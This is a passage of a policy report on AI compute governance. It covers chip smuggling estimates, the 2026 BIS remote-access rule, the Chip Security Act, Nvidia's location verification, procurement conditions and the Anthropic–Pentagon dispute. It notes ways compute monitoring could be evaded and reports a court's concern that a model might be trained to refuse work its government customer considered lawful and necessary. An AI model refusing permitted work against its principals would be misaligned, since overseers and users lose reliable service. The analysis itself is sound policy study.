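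For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It uses figures of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each normally selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also allows for chips that buyers smuggle in without a dealer. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

| Estimated number of smuggled chips (90% range) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
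|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Based on CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | No estimate | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its estimate of sales inside China. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates would share the error.

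Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum for total smuggling, because the total also includes any schemes that remain hidden. This is correct if the allegations are true. Epoch AI is more careful and calls its total of alleged cases neither a minimum nor a maximum, though it thinks actual smuggling is almost certainly higher. A rise in detected cases could mean either more smuggling or better enforcement.

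### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Knowing where chips are does not prevent a foreign company from travelling to use them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The Wall Street Journal first reported the trip, and Malaysia's government said it was verifying such accounts, according to Fortune (2025).

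Epoch AI left foreign cloud use out of its smuggling estimate because the rules in force in April 2026 generally allowed it. BIS reads the older rules more strictly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that those rules always covered chips exported for a data centre whose only or main remote user was a Chinese company, and it advises companies that broke the rules in this way to report themselves.

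Under a new BIS rule, effective 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP of remote computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in US export-control Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit appears to apply to all such customers of a data centre together, so an operator could not sell each of them 12 million TPP.

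Operators also cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several buildings. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites that a physical or digital network joins into one pool of computing power. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators to run finished models or many small experiments. But the sites might count as linked if the company trained one model across them.

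According to The Vanguard USA (2026), operators that already serve these companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. If they don't, they face restrictions on future exports. This threat gives BIS influence over data centres that already have their chips, but only those that want more American chips.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The Commerce Department says it intends the rule to align protections for remote access with those for physical access, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

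### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The limit is therefore about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers. Dividing the limit by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 40% of their top speed. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take a little over a year:

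10²⁵ / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 386 days

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as long, or more than ten and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would halve both times if utilisation stayed the same, because an H100 processes them twice as fast.

The limit therefore makes it impractical to train the largest current models at one data centre without a licence, but it allows many other uses. If one copy of a model needs eight GPUs, an operator can run 94 copies at once on 758 GPUs. The operator can also adapt an existing open model, which takes far less computing than training a new one.

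Better training methods will weaken the limit. At the lowest rate of improvement that Barnett collected, a model that takes 386 days to train today would take about 14 days on the same chips three years from now.

### Customer checks in practice

Before shipping, the exporter must get enough information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew the chips were going to a prohibited use. Without that presumption, exporters would have an incentive not to ask.

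The presumption does not help when an answer is false, and ownership is easy to disguise. C4ADS used corporate records to trace Megaspeed's owners and concluded only that the owners may have ties to China. A chip seller with less time and expertise will often learn less. Governments in the region could help by collecting information themselves. Malaysia, for example, plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use.

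Checking the customer's owner may not be enough, because the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains or supplies AI models for a Chinese company. To detect this, a data centre would have to know who its customers' customers are. It might learn that from contracts and invoices, but not from monitoring its GPUs, which run the same way whether or not a Singaporean client plans to deliver the model to Beijing.

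Applying an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or content to show to users, also requires knowing what the chips are running. The chips must do only this work, and someone has to submit an online report. Like any declaration of use, the report alone does not prove that the chips do no other work.

BIS had already required customer checks when it allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The licence terms, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the final recipient to screen its users and prevent unauthorised remote access. US officials therefore depend on a buyer in China to police its own customers, and they would probably find it hard to inspect that buyer's records.

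The November rule also applies checks at the start of the supply chain. A fabricator or packager needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer by name or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Without this check, a Chinese company could use a front company as the designer and order the chips directly from the factory. An earlier BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) gives manufacturers three ways to overcome the presumption that such a chip is controlled: approved designers, approved packagers or authorized designers. The November rule reduces these options.

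This check is more practical than tracing thousands of resold servers, because there are far fewer chip designers than end users. But it also affects legitimate firms. Designers based in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as authorised, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that lack BIS approval.

### The Chip Security Act

A version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The permitted mechanisms include:

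- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic written confirmation by a US-based company or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, with US firms having to show that they keep continuous control of the chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server.

The Commerce Department could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. This record could serve as the register needed for random sampling.

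The department would have 210 days to report on which methods are feasible and what they would cost, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue final ones. If the Act became law in December 2026, the duty might not begin until late 2027. It would apply to chips already abroad only if someone re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country.

The June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside an area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. These limits favour software that runs on existing chips, and they mean a check can reveal diversion without stopping the new owner from using the chip. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules had become common enough, but it would have to explain the waiver to Congress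 30 days in advance.

The Act has come close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill. The Senate's version included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. As of 3 December, only Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott still had to approve its inclusion in the final version, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. They said the text had changed little and the package could appear within days. As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

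Supporters believe location checks would give investigators leads they lack today. Warren wants every exported chip tagged to show which country it goes to. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so checks that helped its staff decide where to look could be worth having even if some smugglers evaded them.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers fears of surveillance by arguing that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That argument was about the 2025 bill and does not fit the June 2026 text well. A government record of every exported chip's location and user would give officials data about honest owners too, though not in real time.

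The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible, according to Infobae's account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. "Untested" is fair for pings at this scale, since the published demonstrations involved few chips and nobody determined to cheat. The objection that the requirements may be unfeasible is weaker, because the bill also allows audits and written confirmations. The June text addresses part of the industry's complaint by requiring a study of feasibility and cost before the regulations.

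Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the Act, says that Nvidia's representatives took a different position in private. He recalled that when he discussed the technical requirements with them, they responded that of course the company could do it. He said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. He did not ask why the company had not adopted such tracking voluntarily. His account is evidence that Nvidia's engineers may consider the task feasible, but he supports the bill and gave no error rate or cost.

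Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting. This would stop diverted chips from working, though a fault could also disable honest owners' chips.

### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November, three days before Huang's public hearing in the Senate, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for specialised cloud providers outside the United States, often called neoclouds. The tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia had previously required the tool in Southeast Asia, but only for cloud providers that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips.

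The customer installs a program called an agent on each server. The agent reads data from the GPUs but cannot change how they work, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can inspect it. Converge Digest (2026) reports that the service is free and includes Nvidia's existing tools for monitoring GPUs and checking their attestations.

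According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register, Nvidia's agent collects power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay. The chip signs the data with a certificate dating from its manufacture, and the verifier can estimate the chip's location from the network delay, without GPS. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish location during an audit. Until it does, outsiders cannot calculate how large an area a chip could be in, or compare the method with the tests of signed pings.

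Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the system also records how busy the GPUs are, how much data moves through their memory, and how well they communicate with each other. Rahman and Tajdari used similar readings to distinguish training from inference, so Fleet Intelligence might eventually help check workloads as well, if operators could not falsify the readings. Nvidia has not announced such a use.

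The customer sees this information on a dashboard, down to individual servers. What Nvidia sees is less clear. Its cloud service receives the readings, but Tom's Hardware reported before the November announcement that the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer. The press release describes customers proving locations for BIS audits rather than a continuous feed to the government, so BIS would probably see only what a customer or Nvidia presented during an audit.

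This leaves much of the checking to the company that sold the chips. Nvidia knows its hardware best and can withhold sales from customers that refuse to cooperate. But it also earns money from those customers, and the dispute over Megaspeed's GPUs shows why a regulator might want its own access to serial numbers and sites. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty for neoclouds that fail to comply, and TecnoAndroid found no starting date.

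Jacobs pointed out that smugglers could decline to install the original tool, and the requirement closes part of that gap. Nvidia could look for servers that smugglers never switch on by comparing the GPUs each neocloud had bought with those reporting. But the requirement may not cover a front company that does not sell cloud services.

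## Legal and economic analysis of purchasing as a restraint

Unlike export controls, a purchase condition binds only companies that want to sell to the government, so any effect on products sold to other customers is indirect. The evidence for this effect is mostly legal argument, precedents from other technologies and simple arithmetic.

### Four ways to restrain deployment by buying

A government that declines to buy a model keeps it out of government offices. The refusal restrains deployment elsewhere only if the developer needs the sale enough to change or withdraw the product, or if other customers also refuse to buy it. When computing power is scarce, the refusal could increase deployment elsewhere, because the chips that would have served officials could serve other customers.

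A government can also attach conditions to its purchases, such as requiring that an independent body has tested the model. These conditions would affect other customers only if the supplier preferred to sell everyone the same product, or if the contract also limited what the supplier did outside its government work.

Flow-down clauses extend the conditions of a government contract to the supplier's own suppliers. They matter for AI because the company that signs the contract often neither built the model nor owns the chips. Each firm in the chain needs enough bargaining power to make the next one agree, and the condition has to cover the activity the government wants to restrain. For instance, a rule about handling government data would not apply to a training run that used no government data.

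Finally, a government can buy up computing capacity so that others have less. This works only if suppliers cannot build more in time and the government leaves the chips idle or uses them for something other than deploying advanced AI.

### How a voluntary process becomes a contract requirement

A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models before release and disclaimed any power to license them. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argues that agencies can make the process compulsory for their suppliers anyway. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes three routes, from the most formal and visible to the least:

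- Congress can pass a law about what agencies may buy.
- The president can issue an order, which officials then turn into purchasing guidance, changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the main rulebook for federal contracts), or approved departures from it called deviations.
- An agency can write participation into the criteria for a single purchase, without any new law or general rule. A contractor can also demand it from the companies that supply its technology.

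The Department of Energy has already used the executive route for a different policy, a presidential order against ideological bias in AI. The department treats compliance as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and its contract clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier. The False Claims Act penalises companies that seek payment while knowingly breaking a material condition.

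Cybersecurity terms show how the government can enforce purchasing conditions. In November 2026 two related aerospace contractors agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had ignored security terms in their contracts, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). One allegation was that they had stored files with a cloud provider without making sure it met the required standard. The government did not have to point to a cyberattack or a leak. But the alleged false claims went back to January 2018, so a contractor can break a condition for years before it pays anything.

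A buyer can make a condition either a minimum requirement or a scoring advantage. If model evaluation is a minimum requirement, a bidder whose model has not been evaluated cannot win. If evaluation is instead worth, for example, 5 points out of 100, that bidder can still win, but only by scoring over 5 points more than an evaluated rival on the other criteria combined. Tillipman thinks that a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate, and that it can later become a minimum requirement.

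Her argument is convincing where similar companies compete for one contract. It is weaker where the government wants several suppliers at once, because a developer that loses a few points may still be chosen.

### What happened with earlier conditions

One of the three precedents Tillipman relies on is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress made the requirement enforceable in 1998, and the technical standards took effect in 2001. According to Tillipman, vendors had to document how well their products met the standards, and other public bodies and companies began to ask for the same documents. Vendors then found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

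This is the best precedent for a purchasing condition that changed products sold to other buyers. But Tillipman does not measure the change or say how long it took. Lawsuits and accessibility laws outside federal purchasing may explain part of the change.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services as secure, began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office. It soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Its effect on other customers is less clear, because Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for US government work and can meet a federal standard there without changing what they sell to everyone else.

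The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order and says industry opposition narrowed it and delayed it for years. The phase that expanded checks by outside assessors was due to begin on 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July, less than three weeks after her essay appeared, citing "prohibitive compliance costs" (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026).

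Tillipman had written that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. The duty to protect the data survived the suspension, as did self-assessment. But MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a September Pentagon memo directed contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts. A condition about compute would need these independent checks more than the parts that survived. The founder of a five-person company told Congress that he had received a quote of nearly $200,000 to prepare for an assessment and pass it. That cost is a serious objection for small manufacturers, but a frontier AI developer could easily afford it.

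Some of the pressure to get certified continued after the mandate was paused. In a summer 2026 survey by the assessment company Redspin, 78% of contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23% of prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the government, were relaxing their demands on subcontractors (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin has a commercial interest in these results. The certification covers a contractor's own computer systems, so even full compliance would not show that products sold to others had changed.

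Canada has introduced a similar certification for its defence suppliers. MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026) describes three levels, which start with self-assessment and phase in between 2025 and 2028. The similarity may mean that one government's conditions influence another's, though Canada could have arrived at the design independently.

FedRAMP took 11 years to become law, though it worked as a condition of sale much sooner. Even at the slowest rate of improvement in training methods that Barnett collected, a compute threshold would be out of date long before 11 years had passed. A compute condition would therefore have to be set by the executive or informally to take effect in time, and conditions set in those ways are also the easiest to reverse.

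### When a condition spreads to other customers

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published estimate, shows when a supplier would change its product for everyone. The supplier can apply a condition to all its customers at a yearly cost of W, including lost sales. It can instead build a separate government version at a yearly cost of S, or give up the government's business and lose a yearly profit of G. A supplier that cares only about profit chooses the cheapest option:

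cost to the supplier = min(W, S, G)

The condition reaches other customers only if W is the smallest of the three.

The Pentagon's 2025 awards suggest that G is small for the largest developers. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The contract ceiling is about 0.3% of that:

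$200 million / $65 billion ≈ 0.31%

The true share is smaller, because a ceiling is the most the government can spend and Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). Spread evenly, the ceiling is $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's sales. If government and commercial sales are equally profitable, a condition that cost Anthropic more than that share of its sales would be worse for it financially than losing the contract.

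A government acting as one customer could have more influence over a supplier than a single contract suggests. Federal agencies spent $833.83 billion on contracts in fiscal 2025, according to a figure quoted by The Government Contractor (2026). If 1% of that went to an AI company with $65 billion in annual revenue, the $8.3 billion would equal nearly 13% of its revenue. A supplier might also fear losing customers that work for the government, as Anthropic risked doing when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in 2026.

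The cost of a separate version for government depends on the purchasing condition. Technology firms can sometimes sell different products to different jurisdictions, as the government cloud regions show, although *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) claims that they cannot. *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that terms unique to government may require separate systems, new controls and commitments from a vendor's own suppliers, all of which cost money. A developer can usually offer separate data storage or usage rules at a tolerable cost, but to apply a condition on training only to the government version, it would have to train a second model.

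Conditions are therefore most likely to spread beyond government sales if they are cheap to meet and hard to confine to one customer. A required report on a training run is an example, since one report covers the model wherever the developer sells it. A limit on who may use the model commercially is less likely to spread, because it could cost far more than 0.15% of sales and the developer could avoid most of that cost by applying the limit only to the government's version.

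Other buyers can change this calculation by setting the same condition. The Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). Polsky and Doty describe the GovAI Coalition, more than 150 state and local agencies that share a standard form for AI vendors and standard contract clauses. In the model, each buyer that adopts the same condition raises G. One agency buying translation software could not get the product's accuracy figures because the vendor called them proprietary, and such a refusal would cost the vendor more if 150 agencies asked. But Polsky and Doty wrote in the month the templates appeared, so they could not test whether vendors accepted the terms. One of the two works for San José, the city that leads the coalition.

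A government can also loosen restraints through purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, published a draft AI clause in March 2026 that would have prohibited vendors from maintaining safety restrictions, according to the law firm Baker Botts. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that GSA also asked in the draft for an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. If other buyers had copied those terms, purchasing would have weakened limits on deployment.

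### Buying up computing capacity

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count after first-quarter earnings, reported by Tom's Hardware. Buying up 10% of what that would pay for would cost the government $72.5 billion, about 9% of federal contract spending in fiscal 2025. The money would go to the companies whose deployment the government wanted to slow, or to their suppliers, and either could use it to build more.

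Even without that response, the delay would be short. Suppose a government took 10% of all capacity off the market and left it idle. If total capacity kept growing 3.3 times a year, everyone else would get back to the previous level after:

ln(1/0.9) / ln(3.3) ≈ 0.088 years ≈ 32 days

If suppliers used the government's money to replace half of what it had bought, the delay would be about 16 days. To keep the others 10% behind, the government would have to continue buying 10% of a rapidly growing output.

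The delay could be longer if the government bought a component that manufacturers cannot quickly make more of, such as advanced memory. But buyers would then compete for the remaining supply. The richest AI developers could outbid universities and smaller companies, so a purchase meant to restrain frontier AI might affect its developers least.

The Pentagon had the opposite aim in its 2025 announcement. It discussed using the whole government's buying power to obtain AI and computing resources so that agencies could adopt AI faster.

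### What a contract could require about compute

GSA's final AI clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is the best place to look for compute terms in civilian contracts. It applies to large language models (LLMs), the kind behind today's chatbots.

| Possible term | What officials would learn | Closest term in GSA's clause or drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | How much compute went into a model, and where | The March draft asked for training methods |
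| Use verified data centres | Whether declared work matches what the chips did | The final clause restricts where contractors may process government data |
| Evaluate the model before release | Whether it has dangerous capabilities | The final clause lets the government assess a model and suspend its own use |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the government's right to run automated assessments and suspend use. That right could keep a dangerous model out of federal offices, but it would not stop the developer from releasing the model to the public. The data rule generally confines government data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The summaries of the final clause by MeriTalk, Mondaq and Legal 500 list no duty to report training compute or to use data centres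 checked by a verifier.

The clause's flow-down terms also narrowed between drafts. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft would have applied to the whole supply chain, including developers with no direct government contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The objection is reasonable because anyone can download such a model without signing a contract with its developer.

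Under the final version, contractors must pass terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the AI, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). They need not pass on the rules about foreign origin and control for fully open models. The terms therefore cover a cloud company that processes officials' requests, but they cover the data centre where the developer trained the model only if the training used government data.

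A compute condition would need a different trigger. For example, a contract could require a supplier to report every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP behind any model it offers the government, and to make the cloud companies that hosted those runs admit inspectors. The supplier could still avoid reporting and inspection for its other models by not offering them. To close that gap, the contract would have to cover everything the supplier trains, which would make it much more expensive to accept.

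The contractor may also lack the information it must pass on. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that a company that builds a service on someone else's model remains responsible for the clause's requirements. But the company may depend on the developer to tell it about security incidents or changes to the model, and a small reseller has little power to make a developer with billions in revenue disclose more.

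### Legal limits and accountability

Agencies buy most AI as a commercial product under Part 12 of the FAR. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes Part 12 as a way to buy what the market already sells, on commercial terms. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, these rules are a major barrier to finding out how a developer trained its model. They would also make it hard for agencies to get reports on training runs.

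The barrier has exceptions. GSA's clause overrides a contractor's own commercial agreements, and Mondaq expects the industry to keep objecting to that. The Pentagon can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are outside the FAR and whose terms the two sides negotiate. These agreements could include compute terms from the start, but they lack the FAR's default rules for settling disputes. Companies can challenge conditions in court too. Tillipman cites lawsuits over the government's anti-diversity terms for contractors, which dispute how much the government can demand as a condition of doing business with it.

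Her larger objection is to governing AI through contracts at all. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and they lack the public debate and permanence of a statute because officials and vendors negotiate them. She considers them weak at limiting what the government itself does with AI, but very effective at pressuring its suppliers. These positions are compatible, since a government can impose conditions on companies that want its business and still have no dependable way to restrain AI sold to everyone else.

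Secrecy makes the problem worse. Under the 2026 order, the threshold for deciding which models need special handling is classified, so a company that lost a contract because of it could challenge the published terms of the purchase but perhaps not the standard behind them. Tillipman accepts that test questions must stay secret because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. She would publish the general method, let accredited outside assessors do the testing, and confine classified threat information to an annex.

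GSA developed its clause more openly. It published two drafts, and the final version is much narrower than the first. But GSA put the clause into effect as a deviation, with formal rulemaking still to come. This was faster than passing a statute, but a later administration could withdraw the clause just as quickly.

Someone also has to check that suppliers comply. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an analysis of the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that oversees federal contracts. Few contracting officers could judge whether a reported training run was complete, so they would need a central office with technical staff. Tillipman would make CAISI responsible for the public standards, but says it lacks the necessary resources and legal backing.

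## What government purchasing has done to AI deployment so far

In the best-documented case of a government using its contracts to influence an AI developer, the government wanted fewer limits on use. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, so the department excluded it from defence work and turned to its competitors. The federal arrangements that might slow a release, such as testing agreements and early government access, are voluntary.

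### Two limits that nobody could check

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms were looser than those for commercial customers, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The terms permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

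Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the company could not read the scores. Compute verification would not have helped much, because an inspector who knew that a chip was running Claude would still not know whose data Claude was analysing or what officials did with the answers.

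In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. It kept the restriction on autonomous killing because it considered Claude too unreliable for that use, and the restriction on surveillance because it thought existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

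The Pentagon argued that the government, not a company, should decide how the military acts within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also objected on practical grounds, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Waiting for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack would be a serious risk. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and a ban that allows exceptions restricts the customer less than an absolute one.

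### The ultimatum and the ban

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

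Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could work with Anthropic, even on projects unrelated to defence. On 3 March he signed a formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two separate laws. But on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

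Civilian agencies reacted within days, although the dispute concerned military and surveillance uses. The General Services Administration removed Claude from USAi, the platform agencies use to test and adopt AI. The Treasury cut off access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The ban slowed or stopped some government deployment until 26 March, when Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the position before the ban.

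### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| Government action | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies | The California court barred agencies that had acted on it from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | All military contractors, even in unrelated work | The California court ruled that he had no authority to impose it |
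| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | The California court struck it down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The Pentagon and its contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the Pentagon had dropped its main technical argument, which was Michael's warning in March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the summer nobody disputed that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy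 Claude, and wrote that it was free to choose its supplier but not to penalise one in this way.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to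 doubt the company's good intentions but held that those intentions did not matter.

The majority's concern makes more sense for future models than for those already installed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. A developer can train a new refusal into its next model, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and OpenAI, Google or xAI could train in a refusal just as easily. The concern is therefore a better argument for testing every supplier's models carefully than for excluding one supplier.

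Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

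The government's reply is hard to reconcile with the majority's reasoning. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, any developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks could be at risk. But the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so a developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms may be safe, which gives developers a reason to accept them. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects that it will, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

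### How long the Pentagon took to stop

Hegseth's deadline for removing Claude was late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the transfer of Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had finished "months ago".

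People who worked with the Pentagon on AI gave a different account. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several who said that staff were still using Claude a week before the department announced on 5 October that it had stopped, including for intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. Some also described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement unless they meant an earlier period.

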